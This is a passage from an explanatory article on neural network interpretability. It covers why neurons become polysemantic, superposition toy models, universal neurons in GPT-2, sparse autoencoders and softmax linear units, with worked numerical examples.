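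By this measure, −0.75 is better than −1. But the biases in these experiments shrank during training, so a neuron that started at −1 would have moved towards the bottom of the dip. A neuron that starts at −2 has further to move, and because GELU's slope isn't zero there, its weights can change while it still responds similarly to weak and strong inputs. It may then settle into a polysemantic role before its bias reaches the dip. This is an inference from the curve, and Jermyn and colleagues did not test it.

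Their score is also more lenient for GELU than for ReLU because it ignores negative activations, so the GELU result applies only to positive ones. Suppose a GELU neuron has a bias of −1, and one feature raises its output from −0.159 to 0.84 while a second raises it to −0.05. The neuron scores a perfect 1, even though the second feature changes its output by 0.11.

### Neurons that specialise in clusters

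The networks in Jermyn and colleagues' experiments became monosemantic reliably only with intervention. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) found that many neurons specialise during ordinary training on a different kind of data.

The data came in clusters, each with its own rule for the target. One experiment used 25 clusters in a 60-dimensional space. An input's first 25 coordinates showed which cluster it came from, since coordinate c was close to 1 for cluster c and close to 0 for the others. For inputs from cluster c, the target depended only on coordinate 25 + c, through a curve such as a sine or a cubic. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons had to predict the target from the coordinates alone, with no separate cluster label.

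Abedsoltan and colleagues used two scores. The specialisation score measures the direction of a neuron's input weights. For cluster c, let μ_c be the direction that identifies the cluster and v_c the direction that matters for prediction within it. A neuron with input vector w has the score

S = max over c of √(⟨w, μ_c⟩² + ⟨w, v_c⟩²) / ‖w‖

A neuron's score is 1 if its weights lie entirely in the plane of one cluster's two directions. The neuron counts as specialised if its score is at least 0.9. For a gated neuron, both input vectors have to align with the same cluster.

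The monosemanticity score measures the share of a neuron's activity that falls on its own cluster. It is the mean squared activation on that cluster divided by the sum of the mean squared activations on all clusters. A neuron that is equally active on 25 clusters scores 0.04, and one that is active only on its own cluster scores 1.

The table gives the results for this experiment and for one with 50 clusters, whose directions were not at right angles to each other. It covers only the neurons that carry almost all of the network's weight, and the monosemanticity scores are averages over specialised neurons. ReGLU is a gated layer that uses ReLU.

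| Activation function | Specialised (25 clusters) | Monosemanticity (25 clusters) | Specialised (50 clusters) | Monosemanticity (50 clusters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 15.7% | 0.65 | 22.2% | 0.97 |
| GELU | 77.7% | 0.44 | 74.6% | 0.66 |
| ReGLU | 44.3% | 0.95 | 75.3% | 0.99 |
| SwiGLU | 57.7% | 0.67 | 39.9% | 0.66 |

When Abedsoltan and colleagues randomised the weights' directions, almost no neurons counted as specialised, so the alignment isn't due to chance. This supports the premise that features tend to line up with neurons, at least for this kind of data.

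But a specialised neuron doesn't always respond to a single cluster. In the 25-cluster experiment, more than half of the specialised GELU neurons got most of their squared activation from clusters other than their own. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights of 1 on coordinates c and 25 + c and a bias of −1 would fire on half of the inputs from cluster c, but also on 16% of the inputs from each of the other clusters, because coordinate 25 + c varies there too. Only 11% of its firings would come from cluster c.

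If we raise the weight on coordinate c to 3 and lower the bias to −3, the neuron still fires on half of its own cluster but on only about 0.25% of inputs from each other cluster. Cluster c now accounts for 89% of its firings, and its overall firing rate drops from 17% to 2.2%. Both versions have a specialisation score of 1. For a neuron whose weights already match one cluster, a lower bias can therefore make firing rarer and more specific, as we would expect from the argument from sparsity.

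GELU's low monosemanticity scores may partly reflect its dip below zero. Suppose a GELU neuron has a mean squared activation of 1 on its own cluster and outputs −0.17 on the other 24. The squares of those outputs add up to about 0.69, so the neuron scores 0.59 even though it never fires outside its cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues didn't separate this effect from real activity on other clusters.

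They also proved that, for a simplified version of the problem, gradient descent from very small random weights turns each ReLU neuron towards the plane of a single cluster early in training. The theorem concerns the direction of the weights and doesn't guarantee that the neuron fires on only one cluster.

The conditions in these experiments were favourable because the networks had more than 80 neurons for every cluster, and every input belonged to exactly one cluster. A token in ordinary text can have many features at once, such as its language, part of speech and topic, and a language model may represent far more features than it has neurons.

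### Neurons that recur across training runs

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't calculate these scores for its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that reappear when a model is retrained from a different random start, because they expected these neurons to be more likely to have a single meaning. They used five copies each of GPT2-small and GPT2-medium, which are GELU models.

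For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, which removes any special role for individual neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average best correlation was more than 0.5 higher with real neurons than with mixed ones. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.2% in GPT2-small.

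Universal neurons had the properties that the sparsity argument predicts. Compared with other neurons in the same layer, they typically had large negative biases, lower average pre-activations and lower firing rates. Their pre-activations also had very high skew (how lopsided a distribution is) and very high kurtosis (how much extreme values dominate it). Other neurons usually had a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, the values for a normal distribution.

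Skew and kurtosis can distinguish neurons that have the same firing rate. Consider two hypothetical neurons that both fire on about 2.3% of tokens. The first has normally distributed pre-activations with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. It fires whenever ordinary variation pushes its pre-activation above zero, and most of its positive values are small. The second stays close to −1 on most tokens but jumps to about 3 on the other 2.3%. With a standard deviation of 0.3 around each of these two values, it has a skew of about 4.6 and a kurtosis of about 28. Only the second neuron behaves as if it detects something specific.

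Many universal neurons had clear interpretations. The most common kind responded to one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most strongly to the letter on its own and more weakly to tokens beginning with it. Other neurons responded to a comma in the previous token, to negation or to medical text. Gurnee and colleagues identified these partly by hand and partly with the variance test, which gives little weight to weak responses.

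Nearly all the neurons that fired most often had input and output vectors pointing in almost opposite directions, so they weakened whatever activated them. They were mostly in the first quarter of the network and were not universal.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed universal neurons through the training of GPT2-small. More than 80% of those universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting the universal neurons' outputs to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while doing the same to all the other neurons had little effect. This would mean that about 95% of MLP neurons hardly matter, a surprising result that needs confirmation. Nandan and colleagues didn't measure firing rates or test how many meanings the neurons had.

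The statistics of universal neurons do not show that each has only one meaning. A neuron that jumps to 3 on two unrelated kinds of token has the same skew and kurtosis as one that jumps to 3 on a single kind, if both jump on the same total number of tokens. The correlation between copies of a model can also fail to reveal a second meaning that is rare or produces only weak activations.

Gurnee and colleagues found many universal neurons that seemed to have near-duplicates in the same model. This looks wasteful, since one neuron with a larger output vector could have the same effect. They suggest that the duplicates may respond alike to common features but also respond to different sets of rarer ones. Another explanation is that each duplicate is a slightly noisy detector of the same feature, and the model combines them to reduce the error. Very few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights,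 which fits both explanations. If the first is right, some of the neurons that look most monosemantic in GPT-2 have other meanings that these tests would probably miss.

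## How sparse features lead to polysemantic neurons

A network can store more features than it has neurons if the features rarely occur together, but each neuron then responds to several of them. Because the features are rare, the neuron is still inactive on most text, so its inactivity is weak evidence of how many meanings it has.

### Six features in four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, but the network needs six features. Four neurons form six different pairs, so every feature can have a pair to itself:

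| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean text | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recipes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chess moves | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Web addresses | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Song lyrics | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legal citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A feature that is present adds 1 to both of its neurons. Each column contains three ones, so each neuron responds to three unrelated features. Neuron 1, for example, fires on Korean text, recipes and chess moves.

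Let each feature be present on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Neuron 1 is inactive when all three of its features are absent, which happens on 0.99³ = 97.0% of inputs.

A later layer can still detect Korean text by combining the first two neurons:

Korean = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

If only Korean is present, this gives ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If only recipes are present, it gives ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, because one active neuron isn't enough to pass the threshold. The same formula works for the other five pairs. All six features can be read without error whenever at most one is present, which is true of 99.85% of inputs.

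The formula makes errors on the remaining 0.15%. Recipes and song lyrics together set all four neurons to 1, so the formula gives 1 for Korean text when there is none. Chess moves with web addresses and Korean text with legal citations produce the same four values, so no formula could tell these three combinations apart. Korean text and recipes together produce the values 2, 1, 1 and 0. The formula then gives 2 for each of them instead of 1, and wrongly detects chess moves and web addresses. No other combination produces those values, so a more elaborate calculation could get this case right.

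The rarer the features are, the less these errors matter:

| Each feature present on | A neuron is silent on | Two or more features present on | Share of detections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of inputs | 72.9% | 11.4% | 32% |
| 1% of inputs | 97.0% | 0.15% | 5.5% |
| 0.1% of inputs | 99.7% | 0.0015% | 0.6% |

When features are rarer, neurons activate less often, and features that share a neuron are less likely to interfere with each other. A monosemantic neuron for a feature present on 3% of inputs would have the same lifetime sparsity as neuron 1 in the middle row.

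The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of neurons. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, and each neuron belongs to 511 of them. If every pair encoded a feature present on one input in a million, each neuron would respond to 511 features and be inactive on 99.95% of inputs.

### When sharing reduces the error

The pairs in the example were an arbitrary choice. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds arrangements of this kind by itself. Their basic network compresses a list x of n features into a shorter vector h with m entries and then tries to recover the list:

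h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The i-th column of W is the direction that represents feature i, and the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on that feature adds to the loss.

In one experiment the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. A version without ReLU always stored the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when all features were always present. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap first, often as pairs pointing in opposite directions.

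The smallest example is a network that stores two features in one dimension. With W = [1, −1], the network stores h = x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which match the inputs. If x₁ is still 0.8 but x₂ is 0.5, h is 0.3 and the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so the first output is too low and the second feature is lost.

Storing both features in opposite directions gives a lower expected error than storing only the first if the features are sparse enough. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present, and let the two features be equally important. If the network drops the second feature, the best it can do is output that feature's average, and the expected error is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both, errors occur only when both are present, and the expected error is p²/3. Sharing is therefore better when p is below 4/7, or about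 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the threshold falls to 16%, because sharing adds error to the more important feature.

As the probability p that a feature is active falls, the loss from dropping the feature shrinks in proportion to p, while the loss from having features share a neuron shrinks in proportion to p². When features are rare enough, sharing neurons therefore gives a lower loss than dropping features.

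This depends on the ReLU. Without it, sharing would cause errors even when only one feature was present. An input of 0.8 on the first feature would produce −0.8 for the second, an error as large as the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias can push small positive interference below zero so that ReLU removes it too. The −1 in the formula for Korean text has the same role as this bias.

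The calculation also assumes that features occur independently, which is rarely true of text. In the toy networks, features that never occurred together tended to share dimensions, since sharing adds little error in that case. Features that often occurred together tended to get directions at right angles. When there weren't enough dimensions for this, the network sometimes stored only the sum of the features and lost the difference between them.

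Real features also differ in frequency. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) trained similar networks on 1,000 features of varying frequency and found that the networks represented the more frequent ones better. They represented most features either almost fully or not at all. Changing the weight decay, a training setting that usually shrinks weights, changed the amount of superposition, so superposition depends on training choices as well as on the data.

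### From shared directions to shared neurons

The vector h in this network has no activation function, so its coordinates are arbitrary and it has no neurons in the sense used for MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied ReLU to h as well. With ten features and five neurons, many neurons represented a single feature when features were common. As features became rarer, more neurons represented several features. Some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

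This version has a weakness that Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Copying the input doesn't require a ReLU in the middle, so the network tries to avoid it, for example by using positive biases that keep the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. They therefore gave the network a task that needs the ReLU, which was to output the absolute value of each feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

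Computing a feature's absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features without sharing. The network had 100 features. When they were common, each neuron represented one feature. When they were rare enough, the network handled more features by sharing neurons and computed their absolute values approximately. Superposition can therefore support computation as well as storage.

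At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons had one large weight for a primary feature and smaller weights for one or more others. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, and the other features appear only among weaker activations. Someone who reads only the neuron's top examples can therefore miss the other features, and this result gives a reason to expect the same problem in trained networks. The neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic.

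The network sometimes used unequal weights to limit how much one feature interfered with another. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, a neuron has input weights of 2 and −½ for two features and output weights of ½ and 2. An input of −1 on the second feature sets the neuron to ½, which adds the correct value of 1 to the second output and only ¼ to the first. An input of 1 on the first feature sets the neuron to 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to the first output but 4 to the second. Another neuron then subtracts a large amount from the second output whenever the first feature is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero. Because of this correction, we would misjudge the first neuron's effect if we looked at it alone.

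Elhage and colleagues also point out that sharing neurons between features helps because an ordinary layer spends the same computation on an inactive neuron as on an active one. If inactive neurons required no computation, a network could split each polysemantic neuron into a separate neuron for each feature without using more computation, except on inputs where several of those features are active at once. Their preliminary comparisons suggested that superposition would not be optimal in that case. For a fixed number of neurons, though, they expect it to help a great deal, because language contains many very rare features. Their example is a person with a modest public presence, whom the training text might mention less than once in a million tokens.

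### Toy models with GELU and SiLU

Two informal projects repeated the basic toy experiment with other activation functions. In one, *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, Lad and Kostolansky (2023) compared ReLU with five alternatives. Networks with GELU or SiLU usually combined at most two features in a dimension, and one of them dominated. When a network had only one dimension for two rare features, the ReLU networks nearly always stored both, while the GELU and SiLU networks often stored only one. Lad and Kostolansky saw this as an advantage of GELU and SiLU for interpretability.

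The LessWrong post *minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition* extended the comparison to 26 activation functions besides ReLU. Its author found large differences in superposition but little difference in loss. The post is weak evidence about GELU because it reports that GELU showed less superposition than ReLU as features became rarer, but also lists GELU among the functions with the most superposition. The author describes the project as a small exercise without prior hypotheses and suspects that a bug may have caused the odd sigmoid results.

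Both projects changed only the function applied to the network's output. This could explain why GELU discouraged sharing in Lad and Kostolansky's experiment. If W = [1, −1] and x₁ is 0.8, ReLU gives exactly 0 for the absent second feature, but GELU gives −0.17. GELU's dip below zero therefore adds an error whenever one of the two features is present. In an MLP layer, GELU acts on the hidden neurons and a further matrix combines their values, so the dip need not cause the same error. These experiments do not show whether GELU makes a language model's neurons less polysemantic than ReLU would.

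### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Under the superposition hypothesis, neurons become polysemantic because there are too few for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough for every feature, and called this incidental polysemanticity. Before training, random weights make each feature activate some neurons more than others. Training strengthens these differences, so if two features initially activate the same neuron strongly, that neuron can end up representing both.

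Features could end up sharing a neuron by chance, even when there are far more neurons than features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 100 neurons, about 37 neurons would have no feature, 37 would have one, and 26 would have two or more. With 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would still share a neuron.

Lecomte and colleagues found that penalties on neuron activity can make neurons polysemantic, as can noise in the neurons. This seems to conflict with the results of Jermyn and colleagues, whose toy networks became monosemantic under a penalty on activity. The difference may come from the data. In Lecomte and colleagues' set-up, no two features were ever present together, so sharing a neuron caused no interference and training put little pressure on the network to separate them. In Jermyn and colleagues' networks, about eight features were present at a time,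 and sharing led to errors.

The loss function can favour polysemantic neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because no feature can use a combination of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain the result with a network that has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The data has four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time, and each has a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. If it fires on A and B, the network always guesses between two. The cross-entropy losses are

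fires on A only: ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

fires on A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, although with squared error both arrangements would score 0.5. Most of the toy networks above used squared error, whereas language models use cross-entropy, so the toy results may understate how strongly language models favour polysemantic neurons. The example also shows that even the sparsest possible activity doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

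Some neurons may only appear to be polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron that seems to respond to two concepts may be responding to one word with two senses. For example, a neuron that detects only the word "bank" fires in texts about rivers and in texts about money, so a test that labels texts by topic would classify it as polysemantic.

Two experiments could help show whether a shortage of neurons or chance makes neurons polysemantic. If the network is given more neurons than features, superposition should largely disappear, while chance overlaps should become less common but persist. If the network is retrained from new random weights, chance overlaps should pair different features each time. Superposition should produce similar groupings again, because Elhage and colleagues found that it tends to group features by how often they occur together.

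Neither experiment is practical for a large language model whose features nobody has listed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, requires direct evidence to include a decoder, which is a procedure for recovering features from a layer's activations, and a demonstration that it recovers more features than the layer has dimensions. A list of neurons with several labels each doesn't meet this standard. The four-neuron example meets it on nearly all inputs, using ReLU(nᵢ + nⱼ − 1) as the decoder to recover six features.

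### Combinations of neurons in Pythia

Two studies from 2023 applied these ideas to language models. Both used models that are small by current standards, and later work has qualified some of their conclusions.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues searched for over 100 features in the GELU-based Pythia models. To detect each one, they trained sparse probes, classifiers limited to the values of at most k neurons. They scored each probe by its precision (the share of its detections that are correct), its recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that it finds), and F1, which combines the two:

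F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the four-neuron example, a probe for Korean text with k = 1 would have to rely on neuron 1 or neuron 2. It would find all the Korean text, but only 34% of its detections would be correct, for an F1 of 0.50. With k = 2, it could require the values of neurons 1 and 2 to total at least 2, which would raise its F1 to 0.97. We would expect a large improvement from one neuron to a few if a feature shares its neurons with other features.

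Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in early layers for compound words such as "social security". Individual neurons responded to many unrelated word combinations, but a few neurons together identified the compound. There are far more possible word combinations than neurons, so superposition is a natural explanation.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" estimates that the first quarter of the MLP layers uses much more superposition than the rest. This estimate relies partly on those layers' large input weights and negative biases, which accompany superposition in some toy models. But in other toy models, negative biases accompany monosemantic neurons, so they aren't conclusive evidence of superposition.

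In the middle layers, single neurons were enough to detect many broader features, such as whether a text was Python code. Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but not consistently. Some features gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, others split into more specific features, and many didn't change in any clear way.

Gurnee and colleagues say only that the middle-layer neurons are "seemingly" monosemantic. A probe's results depend on the examples in its dataset. A neuron for people in general will score well at separating politicians' names from random words, and a neuron for anything political will score well at separating politicians from other people. A probe also can't reveal a second meaning that its dataset doesn't contain. Low precision can mean either that a neuron has several unrelated meanings or that it represents one broader feature.

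### Neurons and learned features in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. These seldom occur together, so they can share a neuron with little interference. This is consistent with superposition. It is also consistent with incidental polysemanticity, since training puts little pressure on the model to separate features that overlap by chance if they seldom occur together.

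"Towards Monosemanticity" describes sparse autoencoders trained on 8 billion activation vectors to find features spread across neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 items, and the paper focuses on one with 4,096. One item in it responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the item was active. That share was 98% among the item's strongest activations and 25% among its weakest.

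No single neuron tracked Arabic script nearly as well as the learned feature did. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. When Bricken and colleagues checked the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script, they found it in only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction had substantial weights on at least 27 neurons. Increasing the feature's activity made the model more likely to predict Arabic characters, but anyone who examined only neurons would have concluded that the model had no feature for Arabic.

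To compare neurons with dictionary items more generally, one author scored 162 of them without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation, including weak responses. A score above 8 meant that a neuron or item was quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, meaning he had no hypothesis about what the neuron represented, while the median for the dictionary items' activation ranges was 12. One person's scores for 162 cases are limited evidence, but automated tests gave similar results. When a language model used descriptions of dictionary items to judge which tokens the items made more likely, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing.

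The dictionary is also closer to the direct evidence called for in the survey. It had 3,636 items for 512 neurons, not counting 460 items that never or almost never fired. Replacing the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to lowering the loss, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. But the number of items was chosen before training, and larger dictionaries divide features more finely. One had over a hundred items that mostly responded to "the" in different contexts. It is therefore hard to say how many of the items are separate features of the model.

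### Polysemantic items in sparse autoencoders

Later studies found that sparse autoencoders reduce polysemanticity without eliminating it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B, a much larger model, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*. For each of four parts of speech, they found the 80 coordinates of the model's hidden vector with the highest average values. About 38% of these were shared by all four. The share was 18% in an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and lower still in one with 65,000.

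Overlap is a crude measure of polysemanticity, because a unit that responds only to sport would be active on both nouns and verbs in sports articles. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) has a similar problem. It found that the two classes in a film review dataset shared more than 60% of their most active neurons in GPT-2, but a neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be among the most active for both.

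Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also measured how well each coordinate's values separate the categories. Their score is 0 if the values are distributed identically in every category and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For parts of speech, the average rose from 0.34 in the original model to 0.54 with 16,000 items and 0.60 with 65,000. The score somewhat favours rarely active items, because any item active in only one category gets the maximum, and a rarely active item can meet that condition by chance.

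*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why dictionary items become polysemantic. An autoencoder has to balance accuracy against the number of items it uses, so using one item for two features can be more efficient than using two if the features are often present together. This is true even if they occur together no more often than chance would predict. In a layer with too few neurons, by contrast, the safest features to combine are those that rarely occur together. A sparse autoencoder can therefore separate Korean text from HTTP requests and still merge two features that usually appear in the same passage.

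## Softmax linear units: an activation function designed for interpretability

Elhage and colleagues designed softmax linear units, an activation function meant to make features more likely to line up with neurons during training. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, look for features in a model that has already been trained. More neurons looked interpretable in the models with softmax linear units, and performance didn't suffer. But these models seem to have represented other features with weak activations, where they are harder to find.

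### From a sigmoid to a softmax

GELU is close to x·sigmoid(1.7x), so a GELU neuron multiplies its pre-activation by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that pre-activation alone. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The result is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

For a single neuron i, this means

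SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The softmax denominator sums over every neuron in the layer, so a high pre-activation in one neuron reduces the softmax weights of all the others. A sigmoid, by contrast, is the softmax weight of x when the only other input is a fixed 0.

The table compares the two functions for a layer of four neurons, using three sets of pre-activations from the SoLU paper:

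| Pre-activations | Softmax shares | GELU | SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

A GELU neuron with a pre-activation of 4 outputs 4.00 regardless of the other neurons. In a layer of four SoLU neurons, a neuron with the same pre-activation outputs 3.79 if the other three are at 0, but only 1.91 if one of the others is also at 4 and the remaining two are at 1. The two neurons at 1 each output only about 0.02.

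This penalises features that share neurons. Suppose a feature produces a pre-activation vector of length 4. If the whole vector lies on one neuron, SoLU returns a vector of length 3.79. If the feature is split equally between two neurons, as each feature was in the four-neuron example with Korean text and recipes, the length falls to 1.89. If it is split equally among all four, the length falls to 1. With GELU, the length stays between 3.9 and 4.0 in all three cases. A SoLU network can therefore represent a feature more strongly by giving it its own neuron.

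Elhage and colleagues identify three properties of SoLU that might reduce polysemanticity:

- **Lateral inhibition**, a term from neuroscience, means that active neurons suppress others.
- **Approximate sparsity** comes from the same competition, which shrinks even the dip below zero. A GELU neuron at −1 outputs −0.159, but a SoLU neuron at −1 outputs only about −0.006 if another of the four neurons is at 4.
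- **Superlinearity** means that the output grows faster than the input. Raising one neuron from 2 to 4 while the others stay at 0 multiplies its SoLU output by 2.7, compared with 2.0 for GELU.

The softmax suppresses a strong neuron more in a layer of realistic width. If one neuron in a layer of 3,072 has a pre-activation of 4 and all the others are at 0, the others' small shares of the softmax add up, and the strong neuron outputs just 0.07. It needs a pre-activation of about 8 to keep half of its value. In the larger models, Elhage and colleagues computed the softmax over separate blocks of neurons because each chip held only part of a layer. In informal tests, this made little difference to performance or interpretability.

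### The cost in performance, and how LayerNorm removed it

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. We would expect this if superposition helps a network, since a function that discourages features from sharing neurons leaves room for fewer features.

Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm after SoLU. LayerNorm is a standard operation that subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

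LN(a) = (a − mean(a)) / std(a)

Layer normalization usually includes a learned scaling and shift, which are left out here. Adding layer normalization after SoLU eliminated the performance loss. Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models, with and without SoLU, at sizes from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). At every size, the SoLU model performed as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times as large. In most cases, the pair's prediction errors, measured as cross-entropy loss, differed by no more than 0.01 nats out of a total of 1.6 to 3 nats.

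The two kinds of model also did about equally well on seven sets of tests, including science questions, reading and common sense. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia, but neither kind was consistently better overall. The softmax slowed training by less than 1%. The researchers had not tuned training settings for SoLU, so the comparison may slightly understate how well it can perform.

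### How many neurons looked interpretable

Some of the authors compared the neurons by rating them with the quick test described earlier, which takes one or two minutes per neuron and covers only its strongest firings. They saw 60 neurons from each model at each of five sizes, 600 in all, in random order and without knowing which model each neuron came from.

| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU with LayerNorm |
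|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers (four sizes) | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain was similar at each of the four model sizes up to 40 layers. Together, those models supplied 240 neurons of each kind, so a gap of 25 percentage points is unlikely to come from chance in which neurons were chosen.

At 64 layers, the difference is 25 neurons against 20, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters are less likely to recognise in two minutes. Such neurons could still be interpretable given more time. Alternatively, something about depth or training may weaken SoLU's effect. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the evidence for any weakening comes from a single pair of models.

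Another 60 neurons came from a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the ordinary model and the SoLU model. LayerNorm by itself may therefore account for part of the improvement, although the difference from either model was only seven or eight neurons.

The raters also disagreed about the size of the effect. For two raters, the share rose from about 40% to about 60%, and for the third, from about 20% to about 60%. From their discussion afterwards, the third rater seemed to have been stricter, and in particular less willing to ignore weak activations. SoLU's advantage might therefore be larger under a stricter standard, but Elhage and colleagues hesitate to conclude much from one person's ratings.

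### What the neurons responded to

SoLU made the biggest practical difference in early layers. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in understanding early MLP neurons in ordinary models, but they could easily interpret many in SoLU models. Some of these neurons combine the pieces of a word, such as one that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Others distinguish uses of the same token. Separate neurons respond to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and to "<" in Python code, chat logs and web markup.

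In Pythia's GELU layers, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues needed several neurons to identify a compound word. We would expect this difference if SoLU encourages features to use single neurons. But the two groups studied different models with different methods, and Elhage and colleagues chose their examples informally, without a systematic comparison.

Middle layers contained more abstract neurons, such as one that fires on numbers only when they count people. Neurons near the output often split words back into tokens, the reverse of what neurons near the input did. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers".

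The one-layer model allows a firmer check, because its neurons affect the prediction directly. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the matrix that produces the model's predictions shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. One neuron fires on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. The neuron raises the probability of random mixed-case strings and lowers that of common English words. This effect agrees with the interpretation that the raters would have reached from the text alone.

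Elhage and colleagues also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to split into several more specific neurons in a larger one. For instance, the smaller model had a neuron for hexadecimal text, and the larger one had neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. The number of neurons in a model may therefore affect how specific each neuron's meaning is.

### How LayerNorm restores suppressed features

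Elhage and colleagues added LayerNorm hoping to fix problems with the scale of the activations. They came to believe that it also undoes some of SoLU's suppression.

If we multiply a whole vector by 10, its average and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so LayerNorm returns the same result as before. SoLU's denominator is the same for every neuron on a given token, and LayerNorm therefore cancels it:

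LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The model makes exactly the same predictions as one that applies x·exp(x) to each neuron separately and then LayerNorm. The softmax's competition between neurons therefore changes only the activations that researchers read before LayerNorm. Strong neurons still dominate because x·exp(x) rises steeply, from 2.7 at x = 1 to 218 at x = 4.

Three cases in a layer of four neurons show how a suppressed feature can return:

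| Features present | Pre-activations | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature shared by neurons 1 and 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| A strong feature on neuron 1 | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| The shared feature and a strong one on neuron 3 | (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.58, 0) | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) |

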